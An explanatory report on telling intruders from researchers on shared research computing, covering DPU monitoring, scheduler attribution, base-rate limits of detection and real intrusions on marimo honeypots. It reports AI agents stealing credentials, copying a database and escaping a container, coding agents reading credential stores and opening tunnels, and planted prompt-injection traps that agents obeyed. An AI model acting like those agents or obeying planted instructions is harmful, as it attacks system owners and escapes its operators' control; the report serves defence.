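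InfiniBand-based protocols limit how precisely a switch can identify the sender, because their packets contain the connection number at the destination but not the one at the source (*NeVerMore*, 2022). An investigator who knows the machine and the time can look up whose job was running there, but if several jobs shared the machine, the switch records alone may not show which one sent the data. Switches also need security updates. Security NEXT's *NVIDIAのネットワークOSに複数の脆弱性* (2026) reports several high-severity flaws in NVIDIA's switch software.

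A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processors, memory and operating system. Since it sits between the server and the network, it can log connections even if the server's sensor has failed. NVIDIA says that software on its BlueField DPUs can track connections and block unauthorised ones at full network speed. *SkimROOT* (2025), which used a BlueField-3 to filter physics data, describes one mode in which the DPU handles all traffic and another in which traffic can bypass it on the way to the host, so a group that buys DPUs for monitoring should check that they are in the first mode.

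NVIDIA also offers Argus, a program that runs on the DPU and reads the host's memory. It identifies the host's Linux kernel version, uses a map for that version to find the right places in memory, and reports processes, file access and connections. According to NVIDIA, attackers can't tamper with or bypass the DPU's protections, and detection is up to 1,000 times faster than with "software-only agentless approaches". NVIDIA cites no test for the speed figure, and the comparison excludes ordinary EDR sensors, which use agents.

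*RealmEye* (2026) provides some independent support for reading memory from outside. It read a virtual machine's memory this way and found activity that a rootkit (malware that hides itself from the operating system) had concealed. On a clean system, its process list exactly matched the machine's own. But the experiment tested only one known rootkit, on simulated Arm hardware without a DPU, so it can't confirm that Argus is impossible to evade.

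The DPU's isolation also depends on its setup. SkimROOT mentions that a BlueField-3 supports SSH logins from the host, which administrators would need to restrict. On a server without virtual machines, NVIDIA's *DOCA Platform Framework (DPF) Documentation v25.7.0* requires administrators to turn off the IOMMU or put it in passthrough mode. The IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of memory a device can reach, so letting Argus read the host's memory means relaxing a protection against other devices.

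Argus also has gaps in coverage. It depends on maps for particular kernels, so a researcher's custom kernel could cause problems for it, as it does for an EDR sensor. NVIDIA says Argus reads only the Linux kernel's data structures, which don't contain the code in a notebook cell or the calculations on the GPU. NVIDIA's *Networking DOCA SDK Documentation* describes a version tested only with KVM, Linux's built-in virtualisation, and limited to Intel and AMD processors, though NVIDIA has since added Arm support.

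Work moved off the host still uses resources on the DPU. *Communication Offloading on SmartNIC DPUs* (2026) found that memory was the main bottleneck on a BlueField-3, and that competing memory use on the card cut performance by 17 per cent. *TurboRetry* (2026) also reports that it is hard to get both low delay and high throughput when moving network functions to a BlueField-3. Neither study tested Argus. NVIDIA may be right that Argus doesn't slow training on the host, but a group that already uses its DPUs for networking or storage should measure those services with Argus on and off.

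### Code that a scheduler starts

When a scheduler starts a process, that process doesn't descend from the user's login session as it usually would. On a Ray cluster, service processes run on every machine. When a user submits a job, Ray divides it into tasks, and the service processes start workers to run them. These workers normally run under the account that started Ray, which on a shared cluster is often a service account. The EDR telemetry then shows the same account name for everyone's jobs, and each worker's parent is a Ray process.

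In the ShadowRay 2.0 campaign, described by the cloud security company Wiz, intruders submitted jobs to Ray clusters that required no login, then used Ray's own scheduling to run code on every available machine. They mined cryptocurrency and stole credentials, datasets and AI models. A sensor on any one machine would have recorded a Ray worker starting a program, which is normal behavior for a worker. Oligo Security's *ShadowRay 2.0* counted over 200,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, though some were bait set up by researchers, and Oligo had confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or compromised.

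Suppose the sensors on 40 machines record a Ray worker starting a shell at 1:10 a.m. under the account "ray". Ray's job records can show that the shells came from a single job submitted a minute earlier, and what command that job ran. The records may still not reliably identify who submitted it. A user can attach a name to the job, but the submitting program fills it in, so it is no more reliable than the username in a Jupyter message. A gateway that makes users log in before they submit jobs, and records each user's name beside the job's identifier, is more dependable. The gateway's records and Ray's should both go to the central log store immediately, because Ray's may disappear when the cluster shuts down.

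Slurm preserves more, because it runs each job under the user's own account and records whose job it was. Administrators can also have it save the submitted script, which could explain what the job was meant to do. If a web portal submits everyone's jobs under one shared account, the account name is less useful and investigators also need the portal's log. Some groups start a temporary Ray cluster inside a Slurm job, which helps attribution because the Ray workers run under the user's account and Slurm records who started them.

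GPU readings also need to be linked to jobs and users. Last9's *GPU Telemetry (l9gpu)* describes an open-source agent that labels each reading with the Slurm job or Kubernetes pod it belongs to, so an analyst can trace an unusually busy GPU to a job and a user in one search. The agent takes its NVIDIA readings from NVML and DCGM, so it doesn't replace the independent power measurement.

Even a complete scheduler record identifies only an account, which somebody else may be using. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cryptominer Abuses Linux PAM to Hide From SOC Analysts* (2026) describes intruders who gained administrator rights on Linux servers and then deliberately acted under ordinary users' accounts. An investigator who finds a suspicious Slurm job in Ana's name should look for the login that led to it. If Ana had no SSH or portal session around the time the job was submitted, and no scheduled task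 that would have submitted it, the job may not be hers.

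## Why does ordinary research work hide an intruder?

Even with complete records, defenders may not be able to tell an intruder from a researcher, because ordinary research includes many of the same actions. Researchers also do these things far more often, so a rule that catches almost every intruder can still raise a thousand false alerts for each true one. Statistical methods have reduced this problem for some narrow tasks, but there is little evidence that they work well on interactive research. Coding agents are also changing what normal work looks like.

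### Research actions that resemble attacks

MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue gives each attacker technique a name and a number. The table matches common research actions with the techniques they resemble and lists context that could help a defender tell them apart.

| Research action | ATT&CK technique it resembles | Context that suggests research | Context that suggests an intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installing packages | Supply Chain Compromise (T1195) | The project's requirements file lists the package | The installation opens SSH keys or makes a program start automatically |
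| Downloading models | Ingress Tool Transfer (T1105) | The user's notebook or job then loads the weights | The download is a script that installs a background service |
| Running unreviewed code | Command and Scripting Interpreter (T1059) | The code uses only the project's own files | The code reads credentials that the project doesn't need |
| Opening tunnels | Protocol Tunneling (T1572) | The tunnel links the user's laptop to their own notebook | The tunnel leads to an unfamiliar outside server or starts under a service account |
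| Launching jobs | Scheduled Task/Job (T1053) or Resource Hijacking (T1496) | The user logged in shortly before and the project has GPU time | No login or scheduled task explains the job |
| Reading whole datasets | Data from Local System (T1005) or Data from Network Shared Drive (T1039) | A training job reads the data its project normally uses | One process reads the data of many unrelated projects |

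An intruder's action looks the same in the records as a researcher's, so defenders have to tell them apart mostly by what happened before or after it. This context is not conclusive, because a researcher who joins a second project will suddenly read unfamiliar data, and an intruder with a stolen password will appear to have logged in normally. Login records don't help with a malicious package, because the researcher did install it and the intruder is whoever altered it. Defenders have to look at what the package did after installation.

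Commercial alert rules cover several of these techniques. Google Cloud's *Overview of Linux Threats category* lists rules for script interpreters, scheduled tasks and the use of ordinary web services to control a compromised machine. Google asks administrators to load audit rules that record every program start, changes to scheduled tasks and new network connections. In home directories, however, these audit rules record only failed attempts to open a file. If a process running under Ana's account opens her private key, the rules don't record it, and the defender loses one of the most useful clues in the table. Administrators can add a rule to record successful opens of keys, tokens and checkpoints.

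Google also lets customers exclude events from a rule by machine, user, domain or command line. Excluding a researcher who keeps setting off false alerts would also exclude an intruder using that researcher's account. It is safer to exclude a narrow combination, such as one installation command on one build server.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an organisation records 1,000,000 sessions in a year and intruders account for 10 of them, a base rate of 1 in 100,000. A detector that flags 99 per cent of malicious sessions and 1 per cent of benign ones will produce about 10 true alerts and 10,000 false ones, so only about one alert in 1,000 is true. If an analyst takes ten minutes to check each alert, checking them all will take almost 1,700 hours.

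The general formula uses the base rate *p*, the detection rate *d* and the false positive rate *f*. The share of alerts that are true is:

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

For half the alerts to be true in this example, there can be only about 10 false alerts among the 999,990 harmless sessions. That is a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000, which is roughly the same as the base rate and a thousand times lower than the detector's original rate. Raising the detection rate from 99 to 100 per cent would make almost no difference, because it would find only 0.1 more intrusions on average.

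Axelsson applied the base-rate fallacy to intrusion detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The fallacy is the tendency to judge a test by its accuracy alone and forget how rare the condition is. In Axelsson's medical example, a test is 99 per cent accurate and the disease affects one person in 10,000, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill.

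Axelsson imagined a site with a few tens of Unix workstations that produced a million audit records a day, with two intrusions a day that each affected ten records. If the detector caught every intrusion and had a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, 66 per cent of its alarms would be true. If it caught only 70 per cent of intrusions, 58 per cent would be. If the records were grouped into 100,000 events a day, and the detector raised one false alarm per 1,000 events, the site would get 100 false alarms a day and at most two true ones. Axelsson expected the person on duty to stop paying attention at that rate.

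That expectation came from studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, because nobody had run similar experiments on intrusion alarms. The 50 per cent target is therefore a judgement, and a team that can dismiss a false alert in a few seconds could tolerate many more false alerts.

The unit being counted also matters. Axelsson conceded that someone using a stolen account might affect far more than ten records, which would give the detector more chances to catch them. In that case, counting sessions or days of activity is fairer. But two attempted intrusions a day is high for most research groups, and with fewer attempts the detector would need an even lower false alarm rate.

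Axelsson compared this requirement with published tests. Detectors that looked for unusual behaviour had false alarm rates at least ten times too high. The best signature-based detectors, which look for known attacks, came close to the target, but part of this evidence came from simulated networks. They also found far fewer of the attacks that were new to them. Axelsson added that nobody had proved the target unreachable.

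### How far combining signals helps

One way to reduce false alerts is to raise an alert only when several suspicious things happen in the same session. In the illustration above, suppose the organisation has two signals, each with a detection rate of 99 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent. If the signals were independent, both would appear in only 0.01 per cent of harmless sessions. Requiring both would therefore produce 100 false alerts and still catch almost all 10 intrusions. Requiring a third independent signal with the same rates would cut the false alerts to about one.

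Suspicious signals often occur together in harmless research. A researcher who starts a new project may download tools, run unfamiliar code and open a tunnel in one afternoon. Suppose one signal appears in 1 per cent of a million harmless sessions, and a second signal appears in half of those. Both then appear in 0.5 per cent of harmless sessions, so an alert that requires both would still produce 5,000 false alerts.

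Combining more signals of the same type may not reduce false alerts at all. If one harmless session in 1,000 is a project setup that triggers all of these signals, the organisation will still get about 1,000 false alerts per million harmless sessions. It needs a signal that project setup doesn't normally trigger, such as a read of another group's credentials, a job with no matching login, or the use of a honeytoken, which has no legitimate purpose.

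A rule that waits for several signals can also miss an intruder who does only one suspicious thing. The intruder in Sysdig's marimo experiment stole cloud keys without installing anything, so a rule that required a download, a new program and a tunnel would have missed the theft.

### Can software recognise an impostor?

A detector can learn each user's habits and raise an alarm when they change, rather than look for suspicious actions. Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues (2001), in *Computer Intrusion*, tested this on real Unix users. They collected 15,000 commands from each of about 70 people, recording only the command and user names. They left out the arguments for privacy reasons, so they knew that a user had run a copying tool but not which file it copied.

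The researchers chose 50 people as targets and used the other 20 as impostors. Each target's first 5,000 commands served as training data. The researchers divided the remaining commands into blocks of 100 and inserted blocks from the impostors at random. After each clean block, the next had a 1 per cent chance of coming from an impostor. Once present, an impostor had an 80 per cent chance of staying for another block. The people testing the methods did not know how many impostors there were or where they appeared. The data contained 40 impostor incidents, which made up 4.74 per cent of the blocks.

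| Method | What it compares with the user's past | False alarms | Impostor blocks missed | Share of alarms that were true |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Uniqueness | New commands, especially ones few people use | 1.4% | 60.6% | 58% |
| Bayes one-step Markov | Which command follows which | 6.7% | 30.7% | 34% |
| Hybrid multistep Markov | Longer sequences of commands | 3.2% | 50.7% | 43% |
| Compression | How well new commands compress alongside old ones | 5.0% | 65.8% | 25% |
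| Sequence-Match | Runs of ten commands | 3.7% | 63.2% | 33% |
| IPAM | Predictions of the next command | 2.7% | 58.9% | 43% |

The last column is calculated from the published error rates and the experiment's unusually high share of impostor blocks. If only one block in 100,000 came from an impostor, only about one in 3,600 of the uniqueness method's alarms would be real. The first four methods were meant to have a false alarm rate of 1 per cent and none achieved it, so a defender can't assume that a threshold set on old data will produce the intended number of alerts.

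Detection was also slow. When Schonlau and colleagues fixed the false alarm rate at 1 per cent, most methods caught 15 to 30 per cent of impostors in their first 100 commands. After about 1,000 commands, they had caught 40 to 50 per cent, but an intruder who only wants to steal a key may never type that many.

The experiment also suggests that requiring two methods to agree would remove some false alarms without losing many impostors. The four methods that the researchers examined most closely often all found or all missed the same impostor, and the scores of the uniqueness and hybrid methods had a correlation of 0.79. Some users set off false alarms in several methods at once, while others did so in only one. Requiring agreement would not remove false alarms for users whose harmless work both methods flag as unusual.

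Schonlau and colleagues used ordinary people as impostors, which made the task harder than many real cases because a real intruder might behave more strangely. *Masquerade Attack Detection Using a Search Behavior Modeling Approach* used recordings of simulated attacks on Windows and modelled how people searched for information. It detected every impostor with a false positive rate of 1.4 per cent. That is a large improvement in detection, but it would still produce 14,000 false alerts among a million harmless sessions. Researchers also search a lot when they start using an unfamiliar dataset.

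*Computer Intrusion Detection Based on Bayes Factors for Comparing Command Transition Probabilities* (1999) describes an earlier test that is closer to a shared research machine, because it used commands from researchers who shared one computer. The one-step Markov method detected about 78 per cent of inserted blocks, with a false alarm rate of 6.6 per cent. In the blind experiment two years later, its detection rate fell to 69 per cent, while its false alarm rate hardly changed.

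All these Unix tests relied on people typing commands. A comparable detector for notebooks would need a log of the code in the cells.

### Unusual does not mean malicious

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson made a more general case against anomaly detection in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They argued that machine learning is best at finding things similar to its training examples. A spam filter, for instance, is trained on both spam and ordinary mail, whereas an anomaly detector is trained only on normal activity and treats everything else as suspicious. This works when the training data cover nearly all harmless behaviour, but on most networks they don't, because people keep finding new legitimate uses for them.

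They also argue that an online shop loses little if it recommends the wrong book, whereas a false security alert takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can be very expensive. An anomaly score gives the analyst little help in deciding what happened, since it may show that a transfer was larger than usual but not whether it broke a rule. Realistic test data are also scarce, they add, so a detector may do well in the laboratory and poorly on a real network.

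Sommer and Paxson recommended giving machine learning a narrow security task, with a clear idea of which attack it should find and why the chosen data would reveal that attack. This advice suits research machines, where a detector that looks for unusual Python activity would flag each new experiment. It is much easier to test and explain a detector that looks for processes outside the backup service that read every project's checkpoints.

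Recent work at Sophos suggests that anomaly detection does not work well by itself. In *Sophos AI at Black Hat USA ’25*, Gelman and Bergeron searched about 50 million distinct command lines a day for anomalies. The search was useful because it found a varied collection of rare but harmless commands, which they used to train a different detector. A year later, Sophos' *Three-headed dogs and long tails* still described the false positive rates of anomaly detection alone as historically unacceptable. Sophos sells security software, so it would have good reason to promote anomaly detection if it worked well alone.

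### Newer classifiers for command lines

Gelman and Bergeron trained their detector, a classifier, on commands labelled harmless or malicious. They measured it by AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen malicious command higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect classifier would reach 1.

Without the added rare harmless commands, the more sophisticated classifier had an AUC of 0.998 on data from the three weeks after its training period. It scored only 0.61 on a harder, expert-labelled set based mainly on real incidents. Adding those commands raised the second score to 0.89. A buyer who saw only the first test would have thought the original classifier was nearly perfect. Even 0.89 doesn't establish that a product is usable, because AUC doesn't give the number of false alerts at the threshold an organisation would choose.

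Gelman and Bergeron used a language model to label the anomalies, and experts found that its "harmless" labels were correct nearly 100 per cent of the time. If almost all anomalies are harmless, however, a program that labelled everything harmless would get a similar result. That accuracy is good enough for collecting training data, but a team that wants a language model to close alerts automatically also needs to know how many real attacks the model would dismiss.

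*SENTINEL* (2026) classifies Windows command lines to find those that misuse tools already on the machine, a practice known as living off the land. With one false alarm per 1,000 harmless commands, it detected 81.8 per cent of malicious commands, compared with 69.7 per cent for BERT, a standard language model. A looser threshold, flagging about 5 per cent of harmless commands, would produce thousands of alerts a day in a large organisation.

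Even at one false alarm per 1,000 commands, 18 per cent of sessions with 200 harmless commands would include at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. *SENTINEL* also does not show how well such a classifier would work for Linux researchers. Its evaluation did not use telemetry from large organisations, and the paper notes that no comparable labelled benchmark exists for Linux.

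The best evidence from everyday use comes from Google. *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (Momeni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that covers tens of thousands of machines, including Linux ones. It has separate detectors for particular problems, including one for reverse shells, in which a compromised machine connects outwards and gives someone elsewhere a command prompt. A deliberately broad rule first reduces about 250 billion events a day to 70,000. A classifier then cuts these to five, and merging duplicates leaves an average of 0.48 tickets a day.

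The system's threshold depends partly on how many tickets the analysts want, so a small number of tickets doesn't prove that it misses few attacks. A comparison on a year of Google's command lines is more informative. A classifier trained once found 43 real cases and raised 107 false alarms. A version that Google retrained daily with analysts' decisions found the same 43 cases and 10 more, with 30 false alarms. About 64 per cent of its alarms were true, which is above the 50 per cent that is hard to reach according to Axelsson's argument. The comparison can't show how many attacks both versions missed.

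Google's success fits Sommer and Paxson's advice, because each detector has a narrow task and learns from examples of both harmless and malicious commands. Copying parts of the method would also take fairly little effort. Momeni and colleagues found that a simple model based on short sequences of words did as well as larger language models. They used a language model to write 20,000 training examples in about 20 minutes, and these gave better results than a set an expert spent several days collecting. A research group would still need analysts to investigate alerts and feed the results back.

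Hydra is both a Python tool that machine-learning researchers use to configure experiments and a password-cracking program, so a rule that matches the name alone will flag ordinary research. Similarly, a Python command that runs a harmless test inside a simulated terminal shares many words with one that gives a remote server control of a shell. If an engineer narrows a rule to exclude the harmless command, the rule may miss another form of the attack. A command-line classifier can learn some of these differences, but only for commands that appear in process records.

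### Is scientific computing more regular?

Sean Peisert, a computer security researcher at Berkeley Lab, is more optimistic about anomaly detection in scientific computing. He argues that supercomputers mostly run mathematical calculations and that people use them in similar ways, by logging in, preparing a job and submitting it to a scheduler. An office computer runs a much wider mix of programs, such as browsers and email, so unusual activity should be easier to notice on a supercomputer.

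Berkeley Lab's *A Mathematical and Data-Driven Approach to Intrusion Detection for High-Performance Computing* describes a project built on this idea. It attributes the regularity partly to research deadlines and limited computing time. Peisert, Sommer and Paxson all worked on the project, and its publications include *Outside the Closed World*. Their positions are compatible, because Sommer and Paxson object to anomaly detection in open settings and Peisert argues that supercomputing is more closed than most. How well anomaly detection works could easily differ between batch jobs and notebooks.

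There is fairly good evidence that batch jobs follow regular patterns. At NERSC in 2014, 13 applications used half of the computing time and 50 used 80 per cent, although the centre had almost 6,000 active users. Peisert and colleagues also found that applications have recognisable patterns of communication between processor cores. Using 1,681 logs from 29 applications, they identified which application was running with 95 to 99 per cent accuracy.

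Long jobs give defenders time to check. If a job has used hundreds of processors for a day and doesn't match its stated purpose, an analyst can read the code or call the user. To make the job look like a normal application, an intruder would also have to give up some of the stolen computing time. The approach is therefore promising against cryptocurrency mining. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, another US national laboratory, has also developed a system that profiles computing jobs to find questionable use (PNNL, 2020).

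Nobody in the Berkeley experiments was trying to avoid detection, and Peisert described the size of the benefit as an open question. At a hypothetical centre running 10,000 jobs a day, accuracy of 95 to 99 per cent would mean 100 to 500 wrong identifications daily. The NERSC figures count computing time, so the last 20 per cent could include a very large number of small, varied jobs. A job that copies a checkpoint uses little computing time and would probably be among them.

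Machine learning has also changed the workload since 2014. Many training runs follow a regular pattern of reading data, using GPUs for hours and saving checkpoints from time to time. But "Python" is a much less informative label than the name of a climate simulator, and a researcher may try a new model design every week. Defenders would do better to compare a job with earlier jobs from the same project than with every Python job on the cluster.

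Peisert's argument is much weaker for interactive notebooks, because the work doesn't have to follow the fixed sequence that a batch scheduler encourages. *Jupyter Notebook Attacks Taxonomy* describes direct access to data and the ability to run arbitrary code in several languages as part of Jupyter's open nature. Someone exploring a dataset may install three libraries, abandon two of them and download another dataset in one morning.

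The shortage of public Jupyter logs also makes it hard to measure how regular notebook use is. The Unix study is the nearest substitute. Almost half of the command names in its training data were used by only one of the 50 users, although these made up 3 per cent of all commands entered. People repeated a core of familiar commands but differed greatly in the rest. The variety is probably greater in notebooks, because users can define new functions at any time.

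Parts of a notebook hub are still regular enough for anomaly detection. The proxy, the database and the hub's service account normally run the same few programs every day. A shell under the proxy's account is worth an alert, whereas a shell under a researcher's notebook server usually isn't. Defenders can apply the same approach to storage servers and schedulers, which behave much more predictably than their users.

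### How coding agents change normal activity

Coding agents are AI programs that edit files and run commands to complete a task. They often run under the user's account, so a researcher who asks an agent to fix a training script may appear to have issued dozens of commands in a few minutes. The agent may also keep working while the researcher is asleep. Typing speed and working hours are therefore less useful as signs of an impostor.

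Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* reports that AI coding agents on real Windows machines set off detection rules written for human intruders. According to The Hacker News (2026), the analysis used seven days of telemetry from June 2026 and included Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI Codex. The agents decrypted passwords saved in browsers, listed the contents of the Windows credential store, downloaded files with built-in tools and wrote to the startup folder. Security teams have long treated such actions as strong signs of an attack. Sophos adds that agents try other approaches when one fails, which can look like an intruder testing several ways in.

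A week of Windows data can't provide a false positive rate for Linux research machines. The startup folder and credential store don't exist in the same form on Linux. But similar problems are likely, because an agent on Linux may also download tools, read a settings file containing tokens or install a background service. A research group can measure the effect by counting alerts per machine before and after its researchers start using agents.

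Running more commands produces more false alarms, even if each command is no more suspicious than before. At the earlier false alarm rate of one per 1,000 commands, if an agent increases a session from 200 commands to 2,000, the share of harmless sessions with at least one false alarm rises from 18 to 86 per cent. Axelsson warned in 2000 that faster computers would produce more audit data without a matching rise in intrusions, and agents can have the same effect without faster hardware.

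Agents also disrupt detectors that learn a user's habits. When somebody starts using an agent, the old profile no longer fits, so the detector needs new training data. If an intruder is already using the account, those data may include the intruder's commands. When Schonlau and colleagues updated their profiles, they left out suspicious data to keep impostors from contaminating them, but this made some detectors gradually stricter until normal variation set them off.

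An agent usually runs under its user's account name and login UID, so these can't distinguish the two. Process records may help, since they can show that the agent started a shell, which then started the command. In a macOS case that Elastic describes, shells under Claude Code scripted a login to a temporary tunnel address, collected application metrics, opened another tunnel and installed a program that would start automatically. Such cases are hard for analysts because the parent program is trusted, but its child processes do things that would normally justify a serious alert.

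Knowing that a coding agent was involved doesn't establish how serious an alert is. Elastic publishes a rule that raises a critical alert when its endpoint sensor has already flagged a process that descends from a coding agent. The rule could catch an agent that someone has manipulated. But if agents regularly set off the underlying alerts during harmless work, as Sophos found, the rule will also mark many false alarms as critical. Exempting agents altogether would be worse, because an intruder could then use one to attack.

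Security companies are still working out what normal agent activity is. Sysdig (2026) wrote in March that no established detection layer could interpret it. Sysdig was introducing its own attempt to do so at the time, but the Sophos data suggest that the gap is real. Elastic Security Labs' *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic* (2026) suggests joining an agent's log to endpoint events, so an analyst can compare the user's request with what the machine did.

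An organisation can also make agent activity more regular by running each agent under a separate Linux account, or in a container with access to only one project. Process records would then distinguish the agent from the researcher. The agent would have no reason to open the researcher's SSH keys, so an alert on any attempt to do so would produce few false alarms.

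## How were real intrusions on research machines noticed?

Many of the best-documented intrusions on notebooks happened on decoys, machines that security companies put on the internet to record what intruders do. Nobody works on a decoy, so the company can treat every login as an attack. Staff at sites with real users have to tell intruders apart from their colleagues, and there are far fewer detailed accounts of how they have done this.

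### Three intrusions through marimo

On April 8, 2026, a public advisory described a flaw in marimo that let anyone who could reach a server open a command prompt without logging in. Within hours, Sysdig put vulnerable copies online as decoys. The first intruder broke in 9 hours and 41 minutes after the advisory, although nobody had yet published a working attack. Probes came from another 125 addresses in the first 12 hours, but none led to a break-in.

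The intruder ran a short script to check that the attack worked, then came back and looked around by hand. The intruder stole the planted cloud keys 13 minutes after first connecting, and returned over an hour later to read the same file again. Sysdig's figure of under three minutes covers only the visit in which the intruder took the keys.

A group that relied on a vulnerability scanner might have had no warning, because the flaw did not yet have a CVE number, the public identifier that many scanners use. On a working server, the earliest sign would have been a terminal connection from an unfamiliar address, followed by a shell opening the settings file. Defenders would have needed the notebook's connection log to see the connection and file-open events to see the shell open the file.

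The next case began on May 10, more than a month after the advisory. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes an intruder who used the same flaw to take cloud keys from a marimo server. About an hour later, the intruder used those keys to fetch an SSH private key from Amazon's service for storing secrets. The SSH key gave access to an SSH gateway, which people log in to before they can reach an internal network. From there, an AI agent copied an internal database.

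The work on the gateway took 113 seconds. Clark puts the whole intrusion at under an hour, but the timestamps in the same report add up to almost 69 minutes. By those timestamps, the intruder first used a stolen key 62 minutes after starting to search for credentials. If an alert had led somebody to revoke the keys in that time, the intruder would have had to find another way to the database.

Later steps also left clear signs if defenders grouped the records by credential. The intruder made 12 requests to Amazon in 22 seconds from 11 different addresses. Counting requests by address would have revealed nothing unusual, but counting them by key would have revealed all 12. The gateway's login records would have shown eight sessions from six addresses in under two minutes, all with the same SSH key. A researcher who changes networks might log in from two addresses in an afternoon, but is unlikely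 to log in from six in two minutes.

Sysdig published the third case on September 11. According to The Hacker News' *Human Attacker Exploits Marimo RCE, Reaches SSH Bastion in Eight Seconds* (2026), a person opened a new connection to a marimo server at 18:57:22 and had logged in to an SSH gateway by 18:57:30. In between, the intruder's program used a stolen cloud key to fetch the gateway's SSH key, much as in the May case.

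The same person had first connected at 12:52 that day. Mascellino (2026), in *Human Attacker Hits Machine-Speed Exploitation of Marimo RCE*, reports that they spent about four hours writing and debugging scripts on the server before the eight-second run. The session lasted nine hours and included more than 850 commands, about one every 38 seconds. Sysdig did not recognise any of the tools as publicly available attack programs, so a rule that searched for known tools would probably have missed them.

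| Case | Intruder | Fastest stage | From first connection to the end of that stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Person | Took cloud keys in under 3 minutes | About 14 minutes |
| May | AI agent, at least after the notebook | Copied a database in 113 seconds | About 69 minutes |
| September | Person | Reached the gateway in 8 seconds | About 6 hours |

Defenders who first noticed the May or September intruder at the gateway would have had almost no time to act. Morin (2026), in *Four ways AI has fundamentally changed the threat landscape in 2026*, recommends that security teams aim to detect a cloud attack in five seconds, assess it in five minutes and respond in another five. Even a team that met this target would have been assessing the alert when the May intruder finished with the database. An alert when the cloud keys were stolen would have left much more time.

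Tighter cloud permissions would also have helped. Mascellino reports Sysdig's advice to limit a notebook's permissions so that it can't read a gateway's SSH key. The cloud provider would then refuse any request for the key and log the failed attempt, which a notebook has no ordinary reason to make. The log is stored outside the notebook server, so an intruder who controls that server can't simply delete it.

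### Which of these machines were decoys?

Sysdig states that the April machines were decoys with fake credentials. In a follow-up the same month, Sysdig reported that one intruder had used a planted password to log in to a database. Another operator's visit lasted more than three hours. Some operators only collected credentials and installed no malware.

The May case is less clear because Clark never says who owned the machines, and Sysdig's wording doesn't show whether they were decoys. The report refers to a "compromised host" and an "internal database", which could suggest that a real organisation lost data, but Morin refers to a "victim's environment" in what appears to be an account of the April decoy.

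Other details suggest that the May machines were decoys as well. Sysdig had records from the notebook, the cloud account and the gateway, including the commands the intruder ran. Mascellino also reports that every AI-driven intruder Sysdig had profiled exploiting this flaw repeated a marker Sysdig had planted. If that includes the May intruder, Sysdig must have prepared the machine in advance. But Clark's report on the case doesn't mention the marker, and Sysdig could conceivably have been monitoring a customer.

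In September, Sysdig had planted the marker inside the vulnerable container, so the notebook was almost certainly a decoy. The gateway was probably a decoy too, since Sysdig could record the login there.

These cases are good evidence of what intruders look for and how fast they can work when nobody interferes, but poor evidence of how quickly a research group would notice them. Anyone who opens the settings file on a decoy is an intruder, but on a working server the notebook program may open that file whenever it starts, and researchers may open it to change a password. A detector that caught all three intruders on Sysdig's machines could still produce too many false alerts to be useful on a shared hub.

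### A trap that caught only the AI agents

The marker was part of a trap for language models. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) describes an early version, in which researchers put instructions for AI agents on deliberately vulnerable servers. A person usually has no reason to obey such text, but a language model may mistake it for part of its task. The researchers also used response times to help separate AI agents from other attackers.

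Sysdig used similar traps on marimo. *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* (Clark, 2026) describes an intrusion on May 29 in which an AI agent read a planted message and then requested the web address it mentioned. The agent also repeated a hidden instruction that a person at an ordinary terminal would not have noticed. It then broke out of the notebook's container and read the passwords and keys stored for the whole Kubernetes cluster.

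The trap gives stronger evidence of an AI agent than the commands from the May 10 intrusion do. For those commands, Clark relied on signs such as a guess at the names of database tables, output formatted for another program to read, and a stray Chinese comment meaning "See what else we can do". A person's script could produce any one of these. Clark argues that the combination rules out a person, but the report gives the time between commands as both ten seconds and less than a second.

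The intruder in the September case twice inspected the file containing the planted instruction but never repeated the marker. Sysdig called this its clearest sign so far that an intruder was not a language model. It is consistent with the hours of manual debugging, but it isn't proof alone, because a model that has learned to ignore instructions in files wouldn't repeat the marker either.

On a working research machine, a trap like this could raise false alarms, because researchers' own coding agents also read files and some would follow the planted instruction. A fake cloud key is a better choice for most groups, since its use triggers an alert whether the intruder is a person or a program. The intruder who tried Sysdig's planted database password shows that some intruders do use what they find.

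### The European supercomputers in 2020

The 2020 intrusions at European supercomputing centres affected working machines with thousands of users. On May 11, ARCHER, the United Kingdom's national supercomputer in Edinburgh, closed to users after intruders attacked its login machines. Several German centres closed their systems the same week, and the Swiss national centre soon cut off outside access.

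The intruders got in with stolen SSH credentials and moved from one institution to the next. EGI, a federation of European research computing centres, published warnings about two sets of intrusions that spring. In one, intruders mined cryptocurrency at academic data centres, and at one site they had scheduled the miner to run only at night. The other involved supercomputers, and its purpose was less clear.

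A login with a stolen SSH key looks valid in the logs. The machine records the account owner's username and attaches the owner's login UID to everything the intruder does, so the logs attribute the intruder's actions to the owner. The source address can help, but in these intrusions the unfamiliar connections came from other universities, as researchers' own connections often do.

Investigators also recovered a program for removing entries from logs. A copy of the logs on another system would have preserved the deleted entries, and comparing the two copies would have revealed the tampering. Even then, each centre would have had records of only its own part of the intruder's path. If an intruder stole a key in one country and used it in another, different organisations held the records of the theft and the login.

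Public accounts describe what the intruders did in more detail than what each centre noticed first. The centres closed within a short time of each other, so warnings from one to another probably exposed some of the intrusions. EGI published file names, addresses and other traces that administrators could search for. Searching for these is much easier than looking for unusual behaviour among thousands of researchers, but it works only after somebody else has found the intruder, and only if the centre still has its older logs.

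How long defenders had to detect the intrusions is hard to establish for the same reason. The closure dates show when centres acted, but intruders with valid keys could have been present long before. Mining at night would have given staff fewer chances to notice a slow machine, but they could still have checked the scheduler records. A login machine that is busy at night when no user has a session there is suspicious, because heavy calculations should run as jobs on the compute machines.

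### Aqua's attacks on Jupyter servers

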